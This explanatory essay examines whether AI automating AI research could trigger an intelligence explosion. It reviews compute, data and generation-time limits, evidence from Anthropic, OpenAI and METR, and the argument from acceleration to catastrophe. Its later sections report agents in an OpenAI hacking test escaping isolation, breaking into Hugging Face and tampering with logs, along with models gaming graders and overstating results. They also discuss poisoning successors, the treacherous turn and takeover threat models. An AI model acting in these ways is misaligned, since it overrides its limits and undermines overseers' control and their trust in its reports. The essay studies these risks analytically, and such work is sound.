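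Neither result deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 points from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a constant third of training compute, based on a press report about a single year at OpenAI. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices in another way.

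The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be large. If they don't, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers and also more experiments, because each experiment needs less compute. Both inputs then grow together, and compute stops being a separate obstacle. If researchers must test their ideas at close to full size, better software makes the frontier model more powerful but doesn't let the same chips run more experiments of that size. Extrapolating from smaller experiments gives a large one-off gain, but AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to sustain an explosion. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing what they achieve, which would be more informative than another analysis of old spending data.

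A compute bottleneck may also allow a great deal of progress before it binds. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, whose work includes several of the main analyses of software explosions, considered a case in which labour and compute are mild complements. He found that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. An economist would call this a failed explosion because the pace has a ceiling, but it would still mean a year of progress at the earlier pace every 12 days. The ceiling is far lower if labour substitutes for compute as poorly as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

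Compute won't stay fixed either. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, and better AI brings in revenue that can buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a fuller version of their model, and it can keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone is too weak. This route is slower, and people can block it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects.

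### Data

Internet text will soon grow too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress, by 2028 according to Chan and colleagues. They add that people may struggle to write useful training examples for a system more capable than they are. Some researchers believe that much of the apparent progress in AI software comes from better data. If so, a shortage of clever AI researchers may not be what limits self-improvement.

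People usually reply that synthetic data can make up for much of this, as it has in mathematics and programming. The same approach should work for a good part of AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure whether the change helped. AI can also filter existing data, although that is probably a one-time gain. Using AI to help build practice tasks for reinforcement learning is a more open-ended source of improvement.

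So a shortage of data seems unlikely to stop the loop, but it could limit what the loop produces. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so an AI could get better and better at making AI more efficient while improving only slowly at tasks like running a hospital, for lack of good data. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would be less dangerous in some ways but not harmless, because the tasks that are easy to check include much software work.

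### Work that AI can't do

Even if AI does most of the research, the remaining work can limit how much the whole process speeds up. If people do a tenth of the work and take as long over it as before, the process can go at most ten times faster, however quickly the AI does the rest. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law.

A similar thing happens if AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. Imagine a training process with two halves that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute used by one half to almost nothing, the process can't become more than twice as efficient until somebody improves the other half. This is why Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come in spurts.

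However, the ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, long-run acceleration depends on whichever is slower, the growth in what the available compute can do or the decline in the share of tasks that only people can perform. If that share keeps falling fast enough, people never become a lasting obstacle. But a single indispensable task could stop the acceleration if the human work it requires never shrinks. There is little evidence on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they matter.

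Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects friction to keep progress "more linear than exponential" (*Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, March 2026). Lambert argues that agents are good at moving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Most of the effort in post-training goes into gaining the last few per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. Lambert also remembers earlier excitement about AutoML, a field that was supposed to automate the design of models but never changed Lambert's own job.

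Lambert also doubts that more agents will help much. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, perhaps 30 or 40, but few people can think of 300 useful tasks a day, and Lambert shares Salvaggio's worry that copies of one model produce ideas that are too similar. This is a fair criticism of the standard model, which has no upper limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If λ is 0.75 and the workforce jumps from thousands of people to millions of AI systems, progress in the model becomes about 180 times faster overnight, which is not credible. But Chan and colleagues' estimate starts from today's pace and leaves this jump out, so the objection to millions of parallel agents counts less against it.

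Lambert thinks a third source of friction is that people will keep deciding who gets the most expensive resources. No company is likely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of compute unsupervised. Lambert may be right, but this is a prediction about companies' choices, which competition could change. The supervision problem has also eased somewhat since March, as Anthropic has reported a steep rise in research work that AI completes with only high-level direction.

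It is also unclear what "linear" would rule out, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, steady gains on a capability index might come from exponential growth in efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* mentions this as a way progress could be slow even if the self-improvement loop works, since each equal step in ability might need several times more effective compute than the last.

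### Training runs and generation time

A better idea can contribute to recursive self-improvement only once it is part of a working AI system, which often means waiting months for a training run. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training, and more efficient methods can shorten the run itself. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

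The standard model assumes no wait between improvements, so even a tiny one immediately starts helping with the next. Ord replaces this with separate rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time. In most cases, this change removes the infinity. If rounds never get shorter than some minimum, only a limited number can happen before any given date, and each adds a limited amount.

Growth can still be extraordinary. If A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Those five rounds take 15 months if each lasts three months. With continuous improvement, A would become infinite in the time one round takes. In separate rounds its growth is double exponential, so its graph keeps getting steeper but has no vertical asymptote, which would mark a date at which A became infinite.

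To reach a true infinity, the length of each round must shrink towards zero, and quickly. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that, so by the end of year four there have been infinitely many doublings. If the rounds instead took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total length would have no limit, so the process would never reach infinity. When the rounds shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount in each one is sufficient.

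Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the tools around its own model in seconds, but the gains from that soon run out. Designing a better pre-training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI may shorten all of these, but each probably has a minimum duration.

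Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through four phases. At first it is exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, it levels off as the software nears some limit. That limit may be far below the best possible intelligence, and might be only the best that neural networks can do or that the available data allow.

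During the second phase, it would be very hard to tell from the outside how growth would continue. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it could be on its way to infinity, on a path that never gets there, or near the end of a spurt. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can determine which it is, because faster growth at one stage can make up for slow growth at another. Values of r above 1 are therefore evidence for an explosion but cannot prove that one will happen.

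Even without becoming infinite, A would rise about 300-fold if that pattern lasted a year. A minimum generation time also doesn't limit how much changes from one model to the next. If each new model still took three months to make but was four times as good as its predecessor, A would rise 256-fold in a year, and the testers would have seen four models.

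## How much of AI research AI systems now do

The equations for an intelligence explosion assume that AI does all the research. In 2026 it did a large and growing share. Nearly all the evidence on the size of that share comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They know the work best, but they also sell AI models, so it matters how they measured it.

### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines regardless of their value.

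Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but Kwa (2026) finds that output more than doubles under all the standard economic models if each line is as good as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality. Many people at Anthropic believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

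People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but unreliable. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and considered it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Controlled experiments are the best way to measure the effect of AI on developers' speed, but they stopped working at about the time the effect became large. METR ran one in early 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began another that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.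 The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment underestimates the gain. METR also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

### Experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

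The 52-fold speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. The company's engineers have presumably removed most of the easy waste from their own code. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which gives some idea of how much less there is to gain from code that experts have already worked on. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

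In April 2026 the company also reported on a much more open-ended task from alignment research, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The floor for the score is how well the weak model does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60% correct and the ceiling 80%, the people would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

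The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as two people work in a week. But they used only about $18,000 of compute, or $22 an hour, which is far less than a researcher costs. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious weakness because developers run small experiments to learn about large models.

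### Decisions

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. From real research sessions in early 2026, it picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

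These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so winning half of them isn't much of an achievement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly in one decision out of ten, a model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest would beat them about 24% of the time overall. That model would be useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more impressive than either number, although a Claude judge may favour the way newer Claude models write.

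### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how much of the company's research is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of work, and a separate Claude graded the AI's involvement on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 for none to 5 for full autonomy. At level 4, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

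By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached level 5.

Claude again graded Claude's work, and tasks that leave good written records may suit agents best. But such errors could hardly explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. It is less clear how the 26% affects the pace of research, because the work Claude leads may not be what used to slow research down.

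OpenAI's figures from the same month also show its researchers using coding agents more, but they can't establish how much faster the research went. OpenAI made a more concrete claim in July, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, does not mention this.

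### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

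METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

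Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure.

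Some support comes from METR, which calculated that one of the company's leading internal indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

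### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Two critics have proposed other causes.

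Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, so some of the acceleration comes from the extra compute. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour therefore makes progress 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same, but four times as fast if compute also quadruples. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding on training compute doesn't answer this argument, which is about the compute used for experiments.

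The other explanation is that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread begun that year and still being updated after METR's report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that the general acceleration in AI progress seems to come from reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

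This is a good explanation for how the acceleration began, and METR partly accepts it. It is less clear whether it explains why progress was still fast a year later. A new training method should raise the pace once and then leave it steady, as nostalgebraist thinks happened at OpenAI, whereas AI doing more and more of the research should keep raising it. One year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

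A rough calculation of AI's contribution assumes that the extra speed can simply be divided up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. With the 1.4 estimate and half the credit, the figure is 1.2. Even that is a real acceleration, but it is much less alarming than a doubling.

Such figures understate the effect on individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold gain in labour. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the same pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on both labour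 and experiments. If these matter equally, tripling it through labour alone takes nine times the labour, because software progress grows only with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure of nine. However, the calculation assumes that experiment compute has followed its old trend. If Anthropic has twice as much as that trend implies, as it may if Tadepalli is right, the figure falls to four and a half.

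In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI labour has doubled the pace, a shortage of compute can't have been holding research back as severely as some economists believed, though it could still do so later.

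### Where agents fail

In the experiment that Salvaggio cites, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents complete research projects instead of parts of them. The projects came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.

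The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

But the authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers gave them largely the same criticisms as the human experts did, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Apparently they couldn't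 tell which criticisms mattered most.

The sample is tiny. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores are so low that bias is unlikely to explain them. A better model or better tools might have helped, although Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software and saw nearly all the same failures.

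Epoch AI found a similar weakness in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

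### How both sets of results can be true

The usual explanation is that AI is good at tasks with a clear score and bad at open-ended ones, and this accounts for much of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues classify the experiment in which Claude closed 97% of the gap as a scored task, even though the agents chose their own methods, because they could see from the score of every attempt whether they were getting closer. In the two unpublished projects, the agents had no score to help them judge whether a question was worth another day of work.

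But a score is not enough by itself. Epoch AI's test also had a measurable goal, and the models still did badly. A score helps most when many small changes each raise it a little, and less when a large gain depends on an idea that none of those changes suggests. The agents seem to be good at finding small improvements and bad at coming up with such ideas. Since most progress in AI comes from small improvements, they can speed it up a great deal without being able to invent a major new method.

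AI agents also don't need to finish a project alone to be useful. A researcher might spend four days a week writing code and running experiments and one day deciding what to do. If agents did the four days' work in less than half a day, the researcher would finish a week's work in less than a day and a half, more than three times as fast as before, while still making all the decisions. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a supervisor who checked on the agents once a day might also have told them to go back to their first idea, although nobody has tested this.

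Differences in what was measured widen the contrast. METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks, the kind that AI research assistants are best at improving. If agents have sped up work on mathematics and programming scores but not on judgement, the index would show a large acceleration while a test like Kirgis and colleagues' would still show failure. The companies also have stronger models internally than the ones outsiders test, and far more compute to run them on.

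The evidence supports a large speed-up of research that people direct. METR reports that AI working alone can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". This limit matters more if frontier development often needs open-ended research, but Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how often it does. If small improvements are nearly enough, full automation may be close even though agents can't write a good conference paper.

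### Time horizons

Most attempts to predict when agents will manage longer projects use METR's time horizons. METR collects tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of twelve hours usually succeeds at one-hour tasks and usually fails at tasks that take a person a week. The twelve hours measure the person's time, and the model may need much less.

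Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in early 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks with checkable answers. On these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

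At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. It would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, in the autumn of 2027, and a year of work about twelve months after that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the present pace, an error of that size in the horizons would shift these dates by only about four months.

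A more serious objection is that the benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as those Google observed. If the internal horizons were growing as fast as the benchmark ones, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizons grew much more slowly between June and October, in which case the lag is getting longer.

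Internal data has its own bias, because people decide what to give an agent and may break a long project into short tasks out of habit or caution. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-month horizon can do any month-long project. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had time and money left over but lacked the judgement to use them.

### Forecasts of full automation

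In the Import AI essay *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of fully autonomous AI research by the end of 2028 at about 60%. The essay relies heavily on public trends. AI systems now write much of the code and increasingly test it, and time horizons have grown from about 30 seconds in 2022 to twelve hours. These trends are strong evidence that AI will do nearly all of the engineering. A forecast of full automation also has to assume that judgement will improve in much the same way. Anthropic considers this plausible because models have acquired other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes. The 129 research decisions are weak evidence that judgement will improve this way.

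In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted faster progress than it had before. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

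These forecasters' main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several other forecasters changed their minds after the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. If the acceleration is nearer 1.4 than 1.9, or if most of it came from reasoning training, many of these forecasts would have to move to later dates at the same time.

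The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's September figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year, according to Mowshowitz. But the figure was below 1% as recently as February, and agents probably took over the easiest work first, so the last tenth could take longer than the first nine tenths.

These dates may not apply to the whole industry. Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, its October 2026 model, lists both of the company's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing at least one by the end of 2027.

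## The argument from self-improvement to catastrophe, premise by premise

Full automation of AI research is a reason for alarm only if something terrible is likely to follow from it. The argument that something is has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do all of AI research.
2. AI progress then accelerates sharply.
3. Alignment and human oversight do not keep pace.
4. The resulting AI system, or whoever directs it, can overpower everyone else.
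5. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

Yudkowsky supplied the premise that self-improvement could be fast. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a self-improving AI might suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, or "go FOOM". He still had a timescale of weeks or hours in mind, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and he thought the AI could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of the rest of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world, and "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

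Current versions of the argument differ mainly in their degree of confidence. Chan and colleagues describe loss of control as a possibility serious enough to need urgent attention. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

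The list has a gap, because an AI that could overpower everyone might not try to. For the argument to work, a failure of alignment has to leave the system with goals that people would stop it from pursuing if they could, and not merely with some fault.

### Automation and acceleration

The first two premises are plausible enough to plan for, but neither is established. Full automation is better supported, although it depends on AI's judgement improving. A sharp acceleration is less certain, given the estimates of r.

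People who have studied the question closely still disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two of them how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, said about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said more than 50%. They agreed that the difference matters less than one might think, because even a 20% chance requires a plan.

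Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, claims that AI brought more advances to mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but it also attracts far more money. The comparison is better evidence that AI could automate machine learning research than that progress would accelerate, because checking a proof takes far less compute than testing an idea about training.

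### Whether alignment keeps pace

Models can acquire bad goals without anyone intending it. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model could pass this habit on to the successor it helps to train.

Suppose a model has learned to write answers that look right to the program that grades them. Its developer then has it write and grade practice tasks for the next model. Because it tends to pass answers that look right, the next model learns the same habit more strongly, and the developer sees only that scores have gone up. This can happen without the model planning it. Chan and colleagues also worry that a misaligned system might deliberately "poison" its successors. That would be worse, because the system would try to hide the result from tests,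 but the system would first have to solve an alignment problem of its own.

Faster rounds make inherited flaws more likely even if no single round becomes riskier. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw that nobody notices and every later model inherits. The chance of getting through a year without such a flaw is 81% with a new model every three months, but 26% with a new model every two weeks. These numbers are invented, and they assume that flaws never disappear. If each generation of models also became better at finding old flaws, the flaws might die out, depending on whether checks improve faster than flaws become harder to detect.

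Chan and colleagues expect people to become worse at checking the research as they do less of it, because they will have fewer chances to notice problems and will gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. An engineer who hasn't written training code for two years can ask an AI to explain a change, but then has to trust the explanation. According to Nichols, Christiano predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems.

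Oversight has already failed at least once at a leading company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident during a test of its agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The safeguards didn't prevent any of this, but people found out and outside researchers were able to investigate, which suggests that oversight is lagging but still works to some extent.

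It bears on an old objection from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. LeCun argues that people want power because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine will want it only if somebody builds that drive in. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be ambitious, but Bostrom doesn't assume that. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a system might seek power merely as a means. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a hacking test to complete, and they apparently needed no drive to dominate to go far beyond it, though they were a long way from trying to take control of anything.

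Patel's two guests also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem quite nice. It is somewhat reassuring, since they might easily have been worse. But people can still correct today's systems, so these systems' good behaviour is limited evidence of how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would behave.

A more hopeful possibility is that AI will also speed up safety research. The Claude agents that outperformed two human researchers on an alignment problem are an early but limited sign of this. Christiano is partly relying on such a speedup. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, he expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find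 the answer during the explosion.

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Some safety work consists of people deliberating, which faster models don't speed up. Suppose a new generation of AI needs two years each of capability and safety research at today's pace. If AI makes all of this work ten times faster except for a fifth of the safety research, which people have to do themselves, the capability research takes 2.4 months and the safety research 6.7. Safety research is also harder to automate, because a program can't score whether a model is honest when unobserved the way it can score how fast code runs.

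In this example, though, the developer could solve the problem by waiting a little over four months. Alignment falls behind only if the developer refuses to wait. It may well refuse if a rival is close behind, because four months at ten times the old pace would bring more than three years' worth of progress. So the premise is partly a prediction about what companies will do, and they could make it false by waiting.

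### Whether anyone could overpower everyone else

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong to expect one project to pull so far ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people invented many things and each invention helped with the next. In Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, the published text of the debate, he opens with a mock investment pitch for a company called UberTool, which would find tools that are good for improving one another, develop them in private, and then suddenly take over the economy. No sensible investor would believe this, and Hanson asks why an AI project should be different. His real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped his team could use its tools to build better tools. The tools changed computing,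 but the team didn't take over the industry.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson later described the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with resources tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the design of its AI, and the team and its AI then race ahead. He objects that innovation rarely works like this, because most of its value comes from many small improvements spread across many firms (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

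Hanson was mostly right about the kind of progress. AI has improved through many small changes, and competing at the frontier takes billions of dollars. But the gains won't necessarily be spread widely. If agents can find thousands of small improvements, one company with enough agents and chips can accumulate them all. The kind of progress Hanson expected could therefore lead to Yudkowsky's outcome, with a giant company in place of the small team.

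Acceleration would also turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in progress. If the leader starts moving ten times as fast while a rival six months behind has not yet sped up, the gap soon grows from half a year of progress at today's pace to as much as five years. Ord warns that this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The rival may speed up too once it reaches the same point, or it may copy the leader's methods, and the outcome depends heavily on how easily it can do so.

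Hanson has since made another objection, quoted in the LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, that a system big enough to take over would have enormous internal coordination problems, as large firms do, and would have to be a full agent with its own plans instead of a mere tool. The post replies that firms can't rewire their employees, whereas training can adjust every part of a network towards a single objective. This reply works better for one network than for millions of copies working on different tasks. Still, 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves on a message board, which is a reason not to rely on poor coordination.

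Physical and institutional limits may give better protection. Chan and colleagues point out that even an AI that surpassed people at everything would need time to run experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials, and comply with regulation. These limits count heavily against Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that invents and builds revolutionary technology within weeks.

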